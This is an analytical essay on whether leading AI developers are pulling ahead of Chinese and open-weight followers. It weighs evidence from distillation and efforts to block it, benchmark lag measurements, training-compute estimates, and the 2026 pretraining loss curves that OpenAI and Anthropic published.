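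CNAS argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile. MiniMax's behavior supports this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But distillation can be worth the money, particularly for companies that can't easily buy more chips, without being the main source of progress.

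To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base models nor the data. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could equally be because developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they concentrated on skills that customers will pay for.

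*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. The company evidently expected to lose something by not distilling, but its decision doesn't show how much.

### Attempts to stop distillation

Leading companies began restricting distillation more aggressively in 2026. In June, Anthropic announced that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people developing competing models and would not tell them when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). In September, Anthropic accused more Chinese companies of distillation and said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest campaign so far, ThePrint reported.

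The companies have concentrated on protecting the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its internal tests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

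Hiding the reasoning reduces the value of distillation but doesn't eliminate it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on Anthropic's anti-distillation measures, describes one of the company's tests. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent.

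Cutting the data a developer can collect by 90 to 99 percent may also leave enough to be useful. A developer that once collected 400 billion tokens would still get 4 to 40 billion, and the R1 dataset contained only about 4 billion. But current models work through much longer tasks than R1 did, so distilling their skills may take more data.

There are early signs that the restrictions have slowed some followers. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on overseas computing could delay the model further. Also in November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times larger because of its new design.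 If so, the company can still make its own efficiency gains while losing access to others' outputs.

The law gives leading companies less help, so their own technical restrictions are likely to matter more for now. LawAI explains that trade-secret law protects information its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary outputs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, the United States had not put any Chinese open-model company on its trade blacklist over distillation.

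### How slower spillovers widen a gap

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the speed of copying could matter. Suppose that only the leader does original research, and that this research triples its efficiency every year. On a logarithmic scale, the research adds d = ln 3 to the gap between the leader and a follower. Each year, spillovers through all the channels also remove a share s of the gap that existed at the start of the year:

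next year's gap = (1 − s) × this year's gap + d

The gap stops changing when spillovers remove as much as research adds, which happens when

gap = d / s

If s is 1, the follower learns within a year everything the leader knew at the start of that year. The gap settles at ln 3, so the leader is three times as efficient as the follower. If s is one half, the gap settles at 2 × ln 3, or ln 9, and the leader is nine times as efficient.

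| Share of the gap closed each year (s) | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 4.3× | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 | 9× | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 81× | 4 years |

Secrecy can therefore widen a gap even if the leader's research doesn't speed up. Suppose the leader is three times as efficient as the follower when it stops publishing, and that this cuts s from 1 to one half. Its advantage grows to 5.2× after one year, 6.8× after two and 7.8× after three, then levels off near 9×. At that point both developers are again improving threefold a year, but the follower is much further behind than before.

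Blocking distillation would have the same effect if distillation accounted for half of all spillovers. Nobody has measured that share or s. Every channel in the model transfers efficiency, but in practice distillation may copy only some of the leader's skills.

A follower's own research reduces the gap, but by less if the follower publishes it. Suppose the follower's discoveries improve efficiency by 1.5× a year. If it keeps them secret, the yearly addition to the gap falls from ln 3 to ln 2, and with s equal to 1 the leader ends up twice as efficient as the follower. If the follower publishes and the leader adopts everything immediately, the discoveries help both equally and the gap returns to 3×.

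The efficiency ratio between leader and follower can grow because copying has slowed or because the leader's research has sped up. Suppose the leader's research improves efficiency threefold a year and the follower is one year behind, so the leader is three times as efficient. If secrecy lengthened the lag to two years, the leader would be nine times as efficient. The ratio would also reach nine if the lag stayed at one year but the leader's research improved efficiency ninefold a year. Measuring the lag in time as well as the ratio could therefore help to distinguish secrecy from faster research.

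## Has the gap between leading and following models widened?

Public test results do not show a steadily widening gap. In mid-2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed American models, a gap about the same as or slightly smaller than in the previous three years. This is only indirect evidence against the strongest version of the secrecy claim, because the gap reflects compute as well as efficiency and depends heavily on the choice of test.

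### Five measurements of the lag

Epoch AI uses the ECI to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) applied the same index to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026.

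Two governments run their own tests of AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which weren't public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills, and Clark (2026) reports its results in *Import AI 465*.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

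| Measurement | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 (since 2023) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Kimi K3, July 2026, calculated by scaling01) | Narrower than average |
| CAISI, Chinese models | Roughly 8 months | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | Neither |
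| AISI, open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (2026) | Narrower |
| Cloutier and colleagues, open models | 8.5 months (reasoning era) | 4.8 to 6 months (agent era) | Narrower |

The gap widened in only one series, by a month. That is weak evidence of a trend, since the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. The gap in points also grew only slightly, from about 7 to 8.

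Cloutier and colleagues say that the catch-up time halves with each era, though a fall from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 is somewhat less than half. Catch-up time also measures how long followers take to reach a fixed target, so it can shrink without followers getting any closer to the current leader. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in May 2025, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scores about five points higher than the updated R1 on the ECI.

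### How the choice of test changes the answer

Two reasonable measurements of the same model's lag can differ widely. Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight. The ECI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

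Moonshot's own results were more favorable. Across the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of those benchmarks tested cybersecurity. In the British and American institutes' tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. It did beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking.

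DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar split. It looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

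CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. A likely explanation for the uneven results is that followers train more heavily for public benchmarks, as Epoch AI also suspects, and distillation may add to the unevenness. If followers have increasingly tuned their models for these benchmarks, some of the apparent narrowing of the gap isn't real.

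The table also shows why a small difference in scores can be misleading. On an easy test, a model several months behind can score almost as well as the leader. The same caution applies to Stanford's AI Index, which, according to Caixin Global (2026), put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and concluded that the gap had largely closed. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects more generally that a single number hides which abilities lag.

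The measured gap also depends on the date of comparison. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By December 4, it trailed the best of the newer closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Followers look closest just after they release a model, so an average over many dates is better evidence of the gap than a comparison at any one launch.

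### Splitting the gap into compute and efficiency

A leader's advantage in effective compute is the compute ratio multiplied by the efficiency ratio. Suppose the frontier advances at a steady pace and a leader starts with ten times as much compute as a follower. If the compute ratio grows to 30 while the lag stays constant, the follower's efficiency relative to the leader must have tripled. If the compute ratio stays at ten and the lag grows, the follower's relative efficiency has fallen.

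American AI developers have far more total compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that the US has roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Epoch AI's model list gives an ECI score and a training compute estimate for some leading and following models. The most useful comparisons are between models with nearly the same score, because the ratio of their training compute directly shows how much less the follower needed.

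| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores | 142.0 and 142.2 | 150.0 and 148.2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3×10²⁵ and 4.0×10²⁴ | 6.6×10²⁵ and 5.8×10²⁴ |
| Compute ratio | 8.3 | 11 |
| Follower's delay | 3.1 months | 5.7 months |
| Follower's relative efficiency if methods improve 3× a year | 6.2× | 6.8× |
| The same at 10× a year | 4.6× | 3.8× |
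| The same at 60× a year | 2.9× | 1.6× |

The last three rows adjust for the later release date. If OpenAI's methods improved tenfold a year, they improved by a factor of 3.0 in the 5.7 months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Dividing the compute ratio by 3.0 leaves 3.8, so Moonshot would be 3.8 times as efficient as OpenAI on the same date.

These figures are weak evidence against the idea that the leaders have better methods, even though the follower comes out ahead in every case. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and the followers' figures leave out the compute behind any model they distilled. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and tuning for public tests may have inflated its score. If a Chinese model matched GPT-5 only after eight months, as CAISI's tests suggest, the same compute ratio would give 2.5× instead of 3.8×.

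The change over time is probably more reliable than the level, since some of these errors affect every comparison in the same way. The estimated training compute of leading Chinese open models rose by a factor of only 1.45 in a year, from 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP for R1 in January 2025 to 5.8×10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Their ECI scores rose by about nine points over the same year, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than bigger training runs.

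Whether Chinese developers gained in relative efficiency depends on how fast the leaders' training runs grew. OpenAI's total compute spending grows about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If the leaders' final training runs also tripled, a constant lag means that Chinese developers roughly doubled their relative efficiency. But most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, only 1.5 times the estimate for GPT-5. If the leaders' runs grew only that much, Chinese developers just kept pace. They did not fall behind in efficiency in either case, at least up to early 2026.

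Kimi K3 is harder to interpret because Moonshot may have caught up partly by using more compute. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

### Why fast catch-up doesn't remove the lead

MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, 16× to 60× a year, comes from a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores from the Artificial Analysis index and, for each five-point score level, fitted a line through the record-low compute figures. The median line fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, gave 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

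The individual lines vary widely, from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some rest on only two models. Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. As a check, Scher compared two models from the same company, Alibaba, and found that the later one beat the earlier one with an eleventh of the compute after about seven and a half months.

One critic blamed the high figures on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models with a reputation for inefficiency. Scher removed both and still got 16× for the median and 44× for the average, so the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much. The critic also thought it overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for benchmarks. Scher and the critic agreed that 3× a year, the older figure for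 pretraining, was too low for catch-up progress.

A follower can quickly reach the leader's current level and still remain just as far behind. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods on any given date. It reaches the leader's current level once methods have improved tenfold, which takes 6.7 months if they improve 60× a year and 10 months if they improve 16× a year. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so in 6.7 months the leader gains another 8 points. The follower is then still 6.7 months and 8 points behind, and the gap stays the same as long as the compute ratio and both rates hold.

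Eight points is also the average gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, partly because Scher's data include some of the same Chinese models. Still, the match shows that a tenfold compute gap and very fast catch-up can produce roughly the observed lag even if leaders and followers have equally efficient methods. If catch-up ran at 3× a year, however, equally efficient methods would leave the follower about 25 months behind. The observed lag is much shorter, so followers would have to be more efficient than leaders, perhaps because distillation lets them skip some of the work.

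Measuring lag by how long ago a leading model reached the same score can also make the remaining gap seem small. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That forecast depends on a straight trend line and on an ECI score for Mythos that scaling01 had to estimate.

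### Unreleased models and compute at run time

Measuring the gap by release dates understates the leaders' advantage. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between training Mythos and releasing Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add about seven months to the lag for GPT-4 and four for Fable 5, before subtracting any delay on the followers' side. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is widening unseen because developers are keeping finished models secret for longer.

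Others suspect that the gap is widening. According to eWeek, Z.ai founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that it might be, because American companies keep some models unreleased. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their next models. GPT-6 Astra was out by mid-September with an ECI score of 166, about ten points above scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3. At the frontier's recent pace, a ten-point gain takes almost nine months.

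Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A follower can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which raises its score without adding to its training compute. xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 have almost the same ECI score, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train. R1 is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI lists no reasoning setting for the version of Grok 3 that it scored. Some of the apparent 90-fold difference in efficiency therefore probably comes from the compute R1 uses when it answers.

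Grok 3 may also have been inefficient for its size. It was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the higher score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week, so the drop reflects a difference between xAI and Anthropic, but Scher's line counts it as progress over time.

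### Google, Meta and xAI

If secret methods keep followers behind, American companies with plenty of chips should struggle too, and Meta did for a while. According to Epoch AI, Llama 4 Maverick had an ECI score of 132.7 when Meta released it in April 2025, while Google's best model scored 144.0. OpenAI had passed Maverick's score almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's R1 was also already ahead of Maverick, so Meta's problem was not a shortage of chips relative to China.

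A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, compared with 157.7 for the best OpenAI model then available. OpenAI and Anthropic had first passed 155.1 only two months earlier. These scores can't show whether Meta caught up through better methods or more compute, but its recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies outside a small leading group can only fall further behind.

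xAI stayed close to the frontier at a much higher cost. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 and took an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 came out a month later, scored 150.0 and took an estimated 6.6×10²⁵, less than a seventh as much. Both compute figures are speculative, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues ranked xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI in efficiency. If Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly right, though, OpenAI was several times as efficient as xAI, while Moonshot, with far fewer chips, appeared at least as efficient as OpenAI. Large differences between developers therefore do exist, but they don't follow the line between rich and poor companies, or between the United States and China.

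Google has moved in and out of the lead. In November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro led the next-best model by 3.7 points on the ECI, equal to about three months of progress. By July 2026, scaling01 found that Google was behind Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained close, with two ECI points separating GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

Anthropic is the company most likely to be pulling away. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI, 13.8 for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai. Anthropic's compute spending was also growing faster than OpenAI's, so its faster gains could reflect more chips, better methods or both. OpenAI and Moonshot were improving at similar rates, which is consistent with a roughly constant lag between them.

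## What did OpenAI and Anthropic reveal about their own efficiency in 2026?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which leading developers had kept secret. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster in 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, while Anthropic's fell only somewhat faster than before. Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is good evidence that it became much more efficient. But neither company published how much compute each model took to train, so we can't tell from the new data which of them is ahead, or by how much they lead everyone else.

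### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on November 22 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives more precise values for later models: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model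 from November.

These differences look small because loss is a logarithm. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 37 percent, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the 13 models. They left out the unreleased model and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times faster. This ratio is imprecise because the later line is fitted to only a few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending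 on how it fits the trend.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic responded on December 4 with an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan, that included the company's own curve. The table gives the values that 机器之心 read from the charts. AECI is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
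| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
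| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

How much this curve bends in 2026 depends on which models one counts. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, it fell by 0.022 a year, almost the same rate. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which would make the rate 0.031. If the last point is the unreleased November model instead of Fable 5.2, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier one. However, adding an unreleased model to a series of released ones exaggerates the slope, because it appears on the chart earlier than it would if plotted by release date.

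METR reached a similar view in an update to its November analysis, Techkoll reports. It wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Why only the shapes are comparable

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, so the lower number doesn't show that Fable is the better model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The data matters because some text is easier to predict, and the units matter because averaging loss over characters gives a much lower number than averaging over tokens, which usually contain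 several characters each.

A change of units multiplies every value on a curve by the same constant, so the slopes before and after 2026 change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. This makes it reasonable to compare OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up with Anthropic's, which was about twofold at most. The comparison is still approximate, because loss flattens out as it approaches the lowest value possible for a given text, and one company's models may be closer to the minimum for its text than the other's are.

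Changes in training can also move a curve without making models better or worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the examples of using a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) and training a model to do something other than predict the next piece.

### From a loss curve to a compute multiplier

Turning a fall in loss into a compute multiplier takes two more pieces of information. One is how quickly loss falls with compute when methods stay the same. If loss follows the usual formula, L = E + A × C^(−α), then a fall from L₁ to L₂ is worth an increase in effective compute of

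((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

OpenAI has not published the irreducible loss E or the exponent α for its test. To show how much they matter, the table applies invented values for both to the fall from GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761).

| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0 | 31× | 5.6× | 3.2× |
| E = 0.3 | 220× | 15× | 6.1× |
| E = 0.5 | 6,200× | 79× | 18× |

The same fall in loss could represent 3 times or 6,000 times as much effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, which is close to the value in the middle column, but they used tiny models and different text.

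Training compute is also missing. Suppose the true increase in effective compute was 79×. OpenAI's methods then improved about eightfold if it used ten times as much training compute for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-4o, and not at all if it used 79 times as much. This is why Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

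Rough outside estimates, based on the chips OpenAI probably used, put training compute at perhaps 4×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and at least 1.2×10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. Tripling the compute therefore lowered the loss by 0.028. If each further tripling had the same effect, the additional fall of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 90 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP. That training run would need about two million of the chips OpenAI was using in early 2025, so better methods or data must account for much of the improvement.

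But this estimate is very sensitive to how efficient GPT-4.5 was. Some evidence suggests it was inefficient. If it performed only as well as a good training run with half the compute, the factor of 90 drops to about 5, and larger training runs could then explain the whole fall.

A flat loss curve is equally hard to interpret, because a developer that reaches its old loss with a tenth of the compute has become ten times more efficient without moving the curve. OpenAI may have made this kind of progress between 2023 and 2025.

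The curves also leave out everything a developer gains after pretraining, so even a perfect conversion from loss to compute would measure only pretraining efficiency. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on AECI, compared with 149 for o3. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss but scored 10.5 points apart.

### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

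Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the only figure for training compute that either company released, in a post on X the same day as Kaplan's article. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. According to the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. According to backslashN, a follow-up post clarified that this includes post-training.

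"Most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, read the statement as consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used around 3×10²⁶. On this reading, the models below 10²⁶ FLOP are mainly earlier Opus models and smaller ones, which were at or near the frontier when they came out but are not Anthropic's strongest.

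The statement is still strong evidence of progress within Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025, so a 2026 model below 10²⁶ used at most about three times as much. Any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was far more capable than 3.7 Sonnet, and a threefold increase in compute is unlikely to explain the difference. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan draws the same conclusion and argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that a model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its capability than its pretraining loss.

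Training compute is harder to count if some of these models learned from larger ones. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have distilled Mythos into Opus 4.8. If so, the compute used for Mythos also helped improve Opus, but a count of Opus's own training may not include it. It is unclear from the public statements how Anthropic counted this compute.

It is much less clear whether Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals. According to a second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes it is but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are convenient to compare because they are only one point apart on AECI, at 177.4 and 176.4. Suppose Opus 5.5 took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic would then be about five times as efficient as OpenAI if GPT-6.2 Astra took 5×10²⁶, but half as efficient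 if it took 5×10²⁵. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out either possibility. The scores also favor Anthropic slightly, because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

Training a leading model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP may not be unusual. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10²⁵, and the best Chinese open models of early 2026 used about a tenth of that. People who overestimated Anthropic's compute may also have overestimated other companies'. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3×10²⁶ FLOP and, after the announcement, considered a figure four times lower. A fourfold error is about as large as most of the efficiency differences that researchers have tried to measure between closed laboratories.

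Developing a model can also take far more compute than its final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, but also says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A follower with 10²⁶ FLOP could do the final run but would still have to find the methods, which Anthropic found with a research budget many times larger.

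### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up, and gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this should be the default assumption. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. gw suggests that once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and then quickly scale up on chips it already had. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which leaves enough time for a large training run of three or four months.

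The flat part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one. If gw is right, the underlying pace is around 0.04 a year, and the recent rate will fall once the backlog runs out. The unreleased November model's loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the slowdown had not obviously happened by the end of 2026.

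Anthropic's curve is further evidence for gw's explanation. It bends much less than OpenAI's, and Anthropic had no comparable two-year pause in which a backlog could build up. Both companies use AI heavily in their research, so if AI assistance had been the main reason for OpenAI's sudden acceleration, Anthropic's loss should have shown a similar acceleration.

gw's account of the change includes both research and larger training runs, and how much OpenAI's efficiency improved depends on how much came from each. Two years of research arriving at once would be a real efficiency gain, though a delayed one. Larger training runs on spare chips would lower the loss without improving efficiency.

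Some of the bend could also be a measurement artefact. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. The new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o is one possible source of error. If it splits the same code into 5 percent fewer pieces, each piece carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. Without a correction, OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would look much smaller than it was, which would make the later acceleration look more dramatic. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026.

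Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. These models could have become better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. A model's losses on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected the main result. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's private code may be a more unusual test than the public code Ivanov used.

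AI-assisted research may well have contributed too, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other causes using the loss curve. Pachocki's post is some evidence that the largest effects are still to come. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has caused in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

### Whether AI-assisted research lets leaders pull away

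If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, a small lead could grow by itself. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

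Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details might help competitors move faster. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. The redactions show that Anthropic believes it has knowledge its competitors lack and could use, though it may be wrong, since it can't see what they know.

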